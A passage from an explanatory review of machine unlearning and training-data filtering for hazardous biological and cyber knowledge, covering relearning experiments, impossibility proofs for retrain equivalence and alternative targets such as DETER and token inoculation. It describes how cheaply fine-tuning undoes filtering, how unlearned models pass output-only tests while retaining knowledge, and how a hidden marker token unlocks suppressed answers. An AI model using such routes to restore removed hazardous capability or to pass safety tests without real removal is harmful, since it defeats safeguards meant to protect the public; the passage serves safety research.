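But the unfiltered model benefited from the same training and rose to about 0.305, so the gap only narrowed from 0.116 to 0.091, and the remaining difference was statistically significant. The team repeated the comparison on 16 viral datasets from another collection, EVEREST, selecting ones that did not resemble any viral proteins used in the experiments' training. The table gives both results.

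| Share of the gap that non-viral training closed | First collection (ProteinGym) | Second collection (EVEREST) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the unfiltered model before further training | 63% | 33% |
| Against the unfiltered model after the same training | 22% | 20% |

The first row shows how useful the filtered model has become, because it compares the model with the level of ability the filter was meant to prevent. The second shows how much of the filter's effect had disappeared. Most of the improvement came from training that helps any protein model predict laboratory measurements, and perhaps a fifth of the filter's effect was lost.

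Further training that included 13 viral datasets closed 82% of the filtered model's original gap in the first collection and 51% in the second. In the first collection, non-viral data alone closed about three-quarters as much of the gap as the mixture of viral and non-viral data.

This makes it harder to use a retrained model as a safety standard. An unlearned model could match the retrained model exactly at release, and both could still approach the original model's performance after further training on data that no filter would have blocked. A safety team that relies on a low initial score would need to retest the model after training it on permitted data for related tasks.

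Undoing the filter altogether is also cheap, since fully restoring the largest model's average performance cost under $80 in computing time. Costs rose with model size. That figure excludes finding and preparing data, although most of the relevant protein data are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset.

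### What Evo 2 holds about the viruses it never saw

A model may have learned more than its answers show. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for how much genome models can predict about viruses, and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The tests cover the DNA or RNA sequences of human viruses, the effects of mutations in 16 laboratory datasets, and virulence, using published measurements of influenza in mice.

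As released, Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in viruses left out of its training data almost no better than chance. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.034 with the measured effects. Further training raised this to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, whose training data included these viruses.

The team also looked for information inside the released model. Each layer of the model turns a sequence into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict a measured property from those numbers, then tested it on measurements they had held back. Without further training of the model, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with measured mutation effects and 0.46 with measured virulence. The virulence result corresponds to about 21% of the variation between strains (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

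These scores partly reflect what the formula itself learned from viral measurements, in addition to what Evo 2 had already learned. As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama for mutation effects and 77% higher for virulence, which puts Llama at about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's score on both measures. The rest of each score is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from the genomes of other organisms.

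It is also unclear how much an unfiltered Evo 2 would have learned, because no such model exists for comparison. ESM-2 is a weak baseline because it does relatively poorly on viral proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues note. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations for mutation effects as modest and say their findings do not show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

Their tests of sequence prediction are consistent with the finding that models learn little about one virus family from another. After further training on some viruses, Evo 2 could predict a closely related held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger grouping, prediction improved by about 20% in one case and hardly at all in the other. A filter that removes a species but keeps its close relatives therefore achieves little, much like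 deleting a document but keeping a paraphrase of it.

### From sequences to facts

The protein experiments are a cleaner test than the text experiments of what a model can infer about material left out of its training data. Databases record which organism a protein came from, so a filter can find nearly all the viral ones. Missed examples are therefore less likely to explain the third of the scaling gain that survived filtering than to explain the remaining scores of filtered language models.

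But the fraction may not apply to factual knowledge in language models. Non-viral proteins provide evidence about the stability of viral ones because both obey the same physics. Formulas that follow from ordinary chemistry may also be predictable from other data, but results found by trial and error probably aren't.

The scores also reflect partial knowledge differently. A correlation rises a little whenever a model ranks a few more mutations correctly, but partial knowledge may not raise the score on a task that needs every step to be right. Maiwald and colleagues caution that no benchmark yet translates scores like theirs into a level of biological risk.

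Language models may, however, infer more than these protein models, because ESM-2 only fills in hidden letters and can't reason in writing. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering may already be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences when they make a prediction.

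## Can an existing model be made equivalent to the retrained one, and is matching its outputs enough?

Models trained from scratch on filtered data relearned the missing subject more slowly than unlearned models did. But someone who already has a trained model would rather adjust it until nobody could distinguish it from the retrained one. How hard this is depends on whether the observer sees only the model's outputs or can also examine and change its weights.

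### Copying a retrained model's outputs

Many unlearning methods increase a model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) points out that these methods provide no way to tell when to stop. A retrained model would make a much larger error than the original model on some forget examples, such as the mislabelled cat, and about the same error on others. Without retraining, nobody knows the right error for each example, so the methods raise it too much on some and too little on others.

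To find out what would happen if the right levels were available, the team retrained image classifiers without the forget set and recorded their outputs. They then trained the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. They call the retrained model an oracle and this method oracle matching. Oracle matching took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, and the adjusted models also behaved much like retrained ones on images outside the sample. Getting equally close on the forget set by retraining would have taken more than 60% of a full training run.

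Oracle matching needs a retrained model to copy, so it can't replace retraining by itself. Georgiev and colleagues' practical version estimates the retrained model's outputs instead. For each training example i and input x, it uses a number β_i(x), an estimate of how much the presence of example i in the training data raises the output for x. The target for x is then

output of the original model on x − the sum of β_i(x) over all examples i in F.

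If the original model's output is 4.0 and the three forget examples contribute 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, subtracting those contributions gives an estimated target of 2.0. On two small image datasets, matching these estimates worked nearly as well as matching the retrained model's true outputs. Memorization scores alone were not enough when the forget examples resembled one another, because the estimates then had to include each example's effect on the others.

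The weakness is that the estimates require a lot of computation. The team obtained them by training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets of the data, and left this training out of the comparison because a developer would do it only once. A shortcut that needed a thousandth of the computation gave worse results. Nobody could train a leading language model a thousand times, but the experiments show that a small adjustment to an image classifier can make its outputs very similar to a retrained model's.

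### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model adjusted in this way has really lost an ability. They used harmless abilities in place of dangerous ones, and trained two pairs of models:

- **Language.** The original model, with 100 million weights, learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The retrained model saw only the English.
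- **Arithmetic.** The original model, with 300 million weights, learned all four operations along with ordinary English text. The retrained model saw addition and subtraction, with more English in place of multiplication and division.

In each setting, they trained two "students" to reproduce the retrained model's outputs on both the retained and the forgotten material. One student started as a copy of the original model and the other from random weights. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible output. It fell close to zero for both students, so their outputs on this material were almost identical to the retrained model's.

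The team then fine-tuned all three models on the forgotten material for 500 steps. In the language setting this took about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the amount in the original training. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, and recorded the best result at every stage, as a determined attacker would. The student that started as the original model quickly recovered the missing ability, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the retrained model did. This held in both settings and at every learning rate.

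The two students had copied the same teacher, so the difference came from their starting weights. After the original model was trained to behave as if it knew no Korean, its weights still held something that made Korean easy to recover. The other student had also processed a lot of Korean text, but only while copying the predictions of a model that had never learned the language.

### Why identical outputs can come apart

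*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* by Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) explains how this can happen. A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer combines them into an output. Two networks with different features can produce the same output if their final layers differ too.

In an invented example, a model multiplies each of two features by its own final weight and adds the results to get its output. A higher output means a better answer, and the developer wants an output of zero on the hazardous question.

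| | Features for a harmless question | Features for a hazardous question | Final weights | Outputs (harmless, hazardous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Unlearned model | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 and 0 |

The outputs match, but the unlearned model outputs 0 on the hazardous question because one feature cancels another. Suppose training both final layers a little further on the harmless question raises the first final weight to 1.5 in each. The retrained model then outputs 1.5 on the harmless question and 0 on the hazardous one, while the unlearned model outputs 1.5 and 0.5, so harmless training has begun to bring back the hazardous answer.

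Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two models give the same outputs on a set of inputs, and someone makes one training step on the final layer using any one of those inputs. The outputs can stay equal in every case only if, for each pair of inputs, the features overlap by the same amount in both models. (In the example, the features for the two questions overlap by 0 in the retrained model and by 1 in the unlearned one.)

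They also tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier after removing 20% of its training data. They kept each model's features fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise types of flower. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original model 89.7%, but the unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. Unlearning can therefore leave unwanted features behind and damage useful ones, and a developer may discover this only when adapting the model to a new task. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise reports that information about the forget set can remain recoverable from a model's internal activity when its outputs suggest unlearning has succeeded.

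If a student model matches the retrained model's outputs but relearns the removed knowledge much faster, it would meet the weaker version of retraining equivalence, which compares outputs, but not the strictest version, which compares weights. The weaker version may be enough if users can only type prompts. Safety usually requires more, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and developers often keep training their own models after release.

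### Agreement on which questions?

Even the weaker version is hard to verify, because testers can compare outputs on only some of the possible prompts. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models some invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the resulting models with ones trained without the facts to be forgotten. The comparison covered 45 combinations of model and random seed, and the largest model had 1.7 billion weights.

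Many of the unlearned models looked adequate when the questions were worded as in training. When Yang and Yeung reworded the questions, these models' average error was 2.82 units lower (on a logarithmic scale) on the forgotten facts than on facts they had never learned. This corresponds to giving the right answer about 17 times the probability (e^2.82 ≈ 17). The methods had mostly suppressed the particular phrasings they were applied to.

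Yang and Yeung also tried to pass their own improved tests without removing the model's knowledge. They subtracted a fixed amount from the model's scores for the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases, this passed every test that relied on outputs alone.

### Forgotten images that come back

In the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the models recovered an ability by training on examples of it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), found that some unlearned models can recover what they lost without such examples. They used small image classifiers because the forget set is an exact list and retraining is practical. With a language model, it can be hard to tell whether a "forgotten" fact came back because unlearning failed or because the model worked it out from other data.

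The main forget set consisted of 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of the aeroplanes in a dataset of 50,000 images. A model retrained without these pictures still recognised just under half of them, because it had learned from the remaining aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on these pictures to about the same level, so by this measure they succeeded.

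The team then trained the models further on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. The retrained model's accuracy on the 500 pictures hardly changed, but accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for models treated with three of the methods. O'Brien and colleagues had seen something similar when training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, one of those three methods.

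The effect depended on the kind of example. When the forget set consisted of typical aeroplanes, the retrained model already recognised nearly all of them, so there was nothing to recover. The effect was also somewhat weaker when the team replaced the retain set with new images of the same kinds, so using the original retain set seems to help revive what the model learned alongside it.

To explain the differences between methods, Siddiqui and colleagues examined the weights and found that the methods that failed had barely changed them. They also mixed the original model's weights with those of unlearned and retrained models in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. Accuracy never collapsed between the original model and one unlearned with SCRUB, a method that failed, but it did collapse between the original and retrained models, which suggests that those two had reached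 quite different solutions.

They then designed methods that push the weights away from the original. The simplest adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. It resisted relearning much better than most earlier methods. But a model can be far from the original weights without being close to a retrained model. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

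### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Training a randomly initialised student, as Lee and colleagues did, is another way to avoid reusing the old weights. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. The student in the first experiment copied a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have, so the team then tried copying an ordinary unlearned model.

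The researchers applied one of three existing unlearning methods to the original model, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. The weakest result came from a case where the initial unlearning had gone badly. On arithmetic, the RMU method left accuracy at 62% on the retained operations and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method.

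None of the three methods tries to reproduce a retrained model's outputs. The method that did better on arithmetic, for instance, trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability when it sees forgotten material. Matching the retrained model's outputs was therefore neither enough to prevent fast relearning nor necessary to slow it down. Whether the final model had inherited the original weights mattered more.

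Distillation into random weights is expensive because it amounts to training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

With α = 0, the weights stay the same, and with α = β = 1, the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Damaging the weights more made the model relearn more slowly, but repairing it took longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the retrained model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the computation retraining required.

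The saving in labelled data may matter more. Filtering requires judging every training document, whereas the unlearning step here used labelled examples amounting to only about 0.01% of the training data. This could help a developer who has found only a small part of the full concept set, provided that unlearning suppresses the whole concept and not just the examples found.

The evidence from more realistic models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, using the WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. It slowed relearning but lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

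### When the order of training matters

Distillation makes relearning harder, but that does not show that the distilled model is equivalent to a retrained one. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that no general guarantee of equivalence is possible for the family of unlearning methods that needs the least compute.

They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. The standard local method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step by changing the weights to increase error on the forget set. Local methods are attractive because the compute they need does not grow with the size of the retain set.

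Making an existing model equivalent to a retrained one is difficult because developers train language models in stages, for example first on general text, then on instructions, then on mathematics. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. A local method without information about the order applies the same procedure to both.

Yu and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong in linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit such data equally well, and the order of the stages determines which one the model reaches. Suppose one model learns dataset A and then B, the other learns B and then A, and both unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. Each step multiplies part of the difference between them by more than one, so their predictions eventually move apart exponentially. If a difference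 of 0.01 grows by 10% at each step, after 50 steps it is

0.01 × 1.1^50 ≈ 1.2.

The two models' predictions differ by more than 0.2, so they cannot both be within 0.1 of the same retrained model's prediction.

If the order of the stages counts as part of the original training procedure, each model should have its own retrained counterpart, which weakens the result for short runs. But the distance between the two retrained models is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one unlearned model will eventually fail to match its counterpart.

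The objection does not affect the experiments with language models. Yu and colleagues took five open models with about 1 to 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the other three stages in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. They then tried to unlearn the refusals, which makes a model less safe but is a convenient test. Without the refusals, the sequence of stages is always the same, so the four versions of each model have the same retrained counterpart.

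The table shows how far gradient ascent reduced the average logarithm of the probability of a refusal. A higher number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

For the smallest Llama model, the same procedure cut the typical probability of a refusal by a factor of about 2,700 when the refusals came first, but by only about 16% when they came last. Across models and methods, unlearning was almost always slowest right after the model had learned the material. Side effects also depended on the order. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

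The team did not measure which model came closest to the retrained one, but their argument doesn't depend on this, because four models that behave very differently can't all match the same target. A developer could run the method for longer on a model that forgets slowly, but would again need to know when to stop, as Georgiev and colleagues observed.

Training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unwanted reply and then unlearned one of them. The other wording also became unlikely in two of six training orders, but not in the remaining four. A safety team using a local method on a model with an unknown training history could not predict which outcome it would get.

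### Two datasets, one model

Unlearning can be impossible even when training has only one stage. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies forget-only unlearning, in which the method receives only the trained model and the examples to delete.

Suppose a learner takes a set of numbers as positive examples and keeps only the smallest. It produces the model "5" whether it is trained on {5, 6, 9} or {5, 8, 9}. If someone then asks for the 5 to be deleted, retraining would give 6 in the first case and 8 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same input both times, the model "5" and a request to delete 5, and that input isn't enough to determine which answer is right.

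Guessing does not solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the method answers 6. On the first dataset retraining always gives 6, so (ε, δ)-indistinguishability requires any other answer to have a probability of at most δ:

1 − p ≤ δ.

On the second dataset retraining never gives 6, so

p ≤ δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≤ 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5 however large ε is. A coin toss achieves δ = 0.5, which is useless as a guarantee. If the next number could be any of ten values, the same reasoning gives δ ≥ 0.9.

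A developer could hide the difference by adding a lot of random noise to every model, including the retrained ones, but this would make the models less useful. Radić and colleagues prove a lower limit on ε that accounts for this tradeoff. They find similar collisions for several standard learning methods, including one that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Its boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it, so deleting even one can expose differences in the training data that were not reflected in the trained model.

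The learner in the example could prepare for the request by also storing the second-smallest number. To handle the deletion of any m examples, it would need to store more. Suppose it trains on 1,000 numbers drawn from about a million possible values. On a suitable distribution of datasets, the ordinary model carries about 10 bits of information about its data, while a model that supports exact deletion of up to 100 examples must carry about 1,000 bits. Good forget-only unlearning therefore requires the model to memorize data that ordinary training would discard, which is a problem if unlearning is meant to protect privacy.

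It is unclear how much this limits large neural networks, which have billions of weights and memorize some of their training data anyway. They might already contain the information needed for unlearning. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a method could find and use it.

### When deletion requires learning something new

A retrained model may have learned something that the original never did, so unlearning may have to do more than remove knowledge to match it. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which the retrained model learns something new after an arbitrarily small share of the data is deleted.

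Each example in their dataset contains two clues to the correct label. The first is an easy shortcut that always works. The second points to the right label in the retain set and to the wrong one in the forget set. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data, and the second clue has a strength of 0.01 in the retain set and 0.99 in the forget set. Its average value over the full dataset is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

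The original model therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the second clue becomes reliable, and a model retrained for long enough depends mainly on it. To match that model, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model a feature it lacks.

One common method trains the model to give random labels to the forget examples. In this case, this method would leave the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the new feature, even with additional training on the retain set. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but under some conditions it takes almost as long as retraining. The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody knows how often deletions from real training data have this effect. It still shows that access to the retain set doesn't guarantee success.

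### Routes that remain open

Yu and colleagues prove that a method can't be equivalent to retraining if it works without knowing the model's training history and uses no data beyond the forget set. Their proof doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on stronger assumptions to certify the result. Radić and colleagues' result likewise doesn't apply to methods with access to the remaining data or to records saved during training.

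Each of these routes has drawbacks. The certified methods of Guo and colleagues and of Neel and colleagues work for simple models whose training has a single best solution. Many methods for language models use a small sample of retained data, but Yu and colleagues warn that harder tasks may need a sample that grows with the size of the whole retain set. A developer can also split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion affects only one part. Siddiqui and colleagues note that this can reduce accuracy and still require too much computation in the worst case.

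Full retraining is always possible in principle, but even retrained models differ from one another. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining of their small models, the error on individual facts usually changed by less than 0.93 units on the logarithmic scale. Holding an unlearned model to a tighter margin would make little sense.

The impossibility results also apply only to developers who want equivalence. In the example with the two datasets, a developer who only wants the model to stop saying "5" doesn't need to know whether a retrained model would say 6 or 8. Any answer other than 5 will do, as long as further training on the remaining numbers doesn't bring the 5 back.

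## What other targets have been proposed for hazardous knowledge?

As alternatives to matching a retrained model, researchers have proposed targets for the training data, the model's test scores, the effort needed to teach the model the hazardous knowledge again, and who has access to that knowledge.

To compare the targets, suppose a developer wants a model to lose the recipe for a special banknote ink, which would help forgers, but keep the rest of dye chemistry. The training data include 1,000 documents about the ink. The original model answers 80% of four-option questions about it correctly. A model retrained without those documents answers 45% correctly, because ordinary dye chemistry lets it rule out some of the wrong options. Under retraining equivalence, the developer would aim for about 45%.

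### Data far from the unwanted material

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, set a target for the data. They describe the unwanted material by a probability distribution p₁ and the material worth keeping by another, p₂. The developer deletes examples until the distribution of the edited data, p, satisfies

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ a (removal)

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ b (preservation).

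KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as p assigns less probability to samples from the other distribution. The developer chooses a and b. The definition doesn't involve a retrained model, and it can hold even if some unwanted examples stay in the data.

For two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Suppose the unwanted data have mean 0 and the wanted data have mean 2.

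| Mean of the edited data | Divergence from unwanted data | Divergence from wanted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Stopping at 1 is worse than going on to 2 by both measures. Beyond 2, more distance from the unwanted data comes at a cost. Allouah and colleagues prove that when a is at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), the smallest possible b is

b = (√a − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))²,

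which for a = 4.5 gives (√4.5 − √2)² = 0.5. Deleting all the unwanted examples brings the mean to 2. To reach 3, the developer would also have to delete the wanted examples that most resemble the unwanted ones. In the ink case, those would be ordinary lessons on dyes.

This target is appealing in practice because a developer may not have to delete everything. To halve an image classifier's accuracy on cats, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 80% of the cat photographs when they chose at random, but only 50% when they started with the most distinctive ones. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 82%. The reduction was smaller for text. A filter for toxic comments still caught about 88% of the profane ones until the team had deleted about 80% of the profane examples from its training data. A safety team would also set a much stricter goal for weapons knowledge than halving an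 ability.

The method guarantees that a model trained on the edited data will have an average error on the unwanted material at least a − d higher than that of the best possible model for that material, where d measures how far the distribution of inputs alone has shifted. For hazardous knowledge, subtracting d can leave no guarantee at all. Deleting the ink documents makes questions about the ink rare, which increases the divergence. If dye chemistry still implies the same answers, the whole divergence may come from the rarity of the questions. In that case d equals a, and the method guarantees no increase in error. Like retraining, distributional unlearning therefore does not stop a model from inferring what is missing.

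Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergences with a game in which someone sees one data point and guesses whether it came from the edited data or the unwanted data. In the example above, with both sources equally likely, the best guesser is right 84% of the time when the edited data have mean 2 and 93% when they have mean 3. But at mean 3, the best guesser can also tell the edited data from the wanted data 69% of the time, compared with 50% at mean 2. Pandey and Kulkarni show that neither random deletion nor Allouah and colleagues' selective method achieves all the combinations of removal and preservation that are possible in theory.

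Both papers assume that the developer already has representative samples of the unwanted and wanted material. With a dual-use subject, much of the difficulty is deciding which documents belong in which sample.

### Low scores on a hazardous test

Much of the work on removing hazardous knowledge aims to lower a model's accuracy on hazardous questions while keeping its accuracy on general benchmarks. Li and colleagues set this target, which is simpler than equivalence to retraining, with their WMDP benchmark. The hope is that a model without the knowledge WMDP covers will also lack the more sensitive details the team left out of it.

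Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combine the two accuracies into one number. With W for accuracy on WMDP and M for accuracy on MMLU, both corrected for guessing, it amounts to

score = (1 − (W − 0.25)/0.75) × (M − 0.25)/0.75.

By this formula, Li and colleagues' early results on the biosecurity questions would raise Zephyr-7B's score from 0.21 to 0.40. Any fall in W raises the score until W reaches the level of guessing. In the ink case, the retrained model's 45% would lower its score.

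The main objection is that a model can stop giving the right answers on a test while the knowledge stays in its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects the model's internal activity as it processes a question, without changing any weights. With this method, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. Anyone who ran the same weights without the redirection would get the original model back.

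Methods that do change the weights can also leave knowledge in the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that unlearned models keep widespread internal access to the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Among models unlearned with the same method, those with more of this access recovered more of the knowledge when attacked, although the measure of access could not predict which individual facts would return.

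A low score can also mean that a method has removed too much. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, estimates that the documents supplied for unlearning teach only 10–15% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions. This estimate is rough because it relies on five matches between questions and documents. Methods that target those documents lower the score by about three to five points. RMU lowers it much further by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field, including questions that the documents never covered.

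Even a test built around a retrained model can become just a score to optimize. Yoon and colleagues cite TOFU, a benchmark that compares an unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's. Several later papers used its questions but dropped the comparison, and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as success. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* accepts simple scores for tracking research progress, but not as evidence where safety depends on the result. It calls for tests in which someone tries to extract the knowledge.

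### A high cost of learning the subject

If people can download a model's weights, its developer may care less about what the model knows on release than about how much work it takes to teach it the hazardous knowledge it lacks. The filtering experiments measured this work as a check on models that were meant to lack such knowledge. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi treat requiring a lot of work as a goal in itself.

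They used medicine as a harmless stand-in, as Rathi and Radford had done, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights. They ranked the training documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the text. Ordinary filtering would stop there. After every 50 training steps on the remaining text, DETER also takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

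The team then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
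| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, teaching the material to a DETER model required about 20 times as much text as teaching it to a model trained with document filtering alone. So a model can be harder to teach than one that never trained on the material. Nothing in a filtered model's training makes the subject harder to learn, and its general knowledge of language and biology helps it learn quickly.

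Glarou and Jaggi don't know why suppression during training works so well. A higher error at the start of fine-tuning is not enough to explain it. In one comparison, they let the ordinary and suppression steps share the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. The model's error on medical text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they kept the averages separate. Yet the model trained with shared averages took slightly less fine-tuning to restore, and nearly all of its extra error disappeared within the first few steps.

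The side effects were fairly small. At the largest model size, error on general text hardly changed, and error on biology questions rose by 0.59 compared with an unfiltered model. Filtering alone raised error on biology questions by 0.44, and DETER raised error on medical questions by 4.09.

In absolute terms, the protection is still weak. Two million tokens is roughly fifteen long books, or about 0.01% of the text the largest model was trained on. The twentyfold figure applies only to predicting research articles. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from scratch only once, and they don't claim that the trend will continue in larger models or for truly hazardous subjects.

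A target based on how many tokens an attacker needs to recover the knowledge has no natural threshold, so somebody has to decide how many are enough. A better attack would need fewer. This target also doesn't cover users who supply the missing facts in the prompt.

### Knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for leaving hazardous knowledge in the model and controlling when the model outputs it. Their method, token inoculation, starts from a finished chat model and uses a special token as a marker.

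First, they train the model further on the biology papers supplied with WMDP. A scoring rule rates how hazardous each sentence is, and they put the marker before the highest-rated 40.5% of sentences. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the marker placed before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal in place of the answer. The model learns to give the answer after the marker and to refuse without it. The provider never inserts the marker when it offers the model to the public.

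On Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Average accuracy on the tested MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the marked answers lowered WMDP accuracy to 1.9% but also lowered MMLU accuracy to 47.9%, because the model refused too many harmless questions. The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B. WMDP accuracy was still 30.2%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

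The team also asked questions without answer options. Three language models checked the replies to the hazardous questions for details that someone could act on, and the table counts every reply in which at least one model found such details.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Replies with actionable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
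| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Token inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training only | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |

RMU's row shows another weakness of test scores, which is that a wrong answer can still contain useful details. The model trained with RMU got 91% of the hazardous questions wrong without refusing them. Token inoculation preserved more knowledge of neighbouring science than refusal training did, but the model gave about twice as many actionable replies. It also still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions.

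Lee, Han and Yun think that a model needs to know the hazardous answers in order to refuse precisely. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). However, Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions well, though those models only had to tell medicine from everything else and did worse at telling unfamiliar subjects apart.

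The knowledge is still in the weights, so the method protects only models that the provider keeps on its own servers. Typing the marker into a question didn't help ordinary users, since the model then refused slightly more often. But someone who held the weights could insert the marker directly before the answer, as the training did. The scoring rule also relies on keywords, and changing what counts as hazardous means training the model again.

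### Different versions for different users

A bank's chemists may need the ink recipe that the developer wants to keep from forgers. Li and colleagues suggested giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the unrestricted one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, with finer levels of access for trusted researchers.

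In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version automatically passes certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to an older, less capable model. This arrangement removes nothing from the weights. It succeeds if approved users get answers and others don't, and it fails if someone disguises a request, poses as an approved user or steals the weights.

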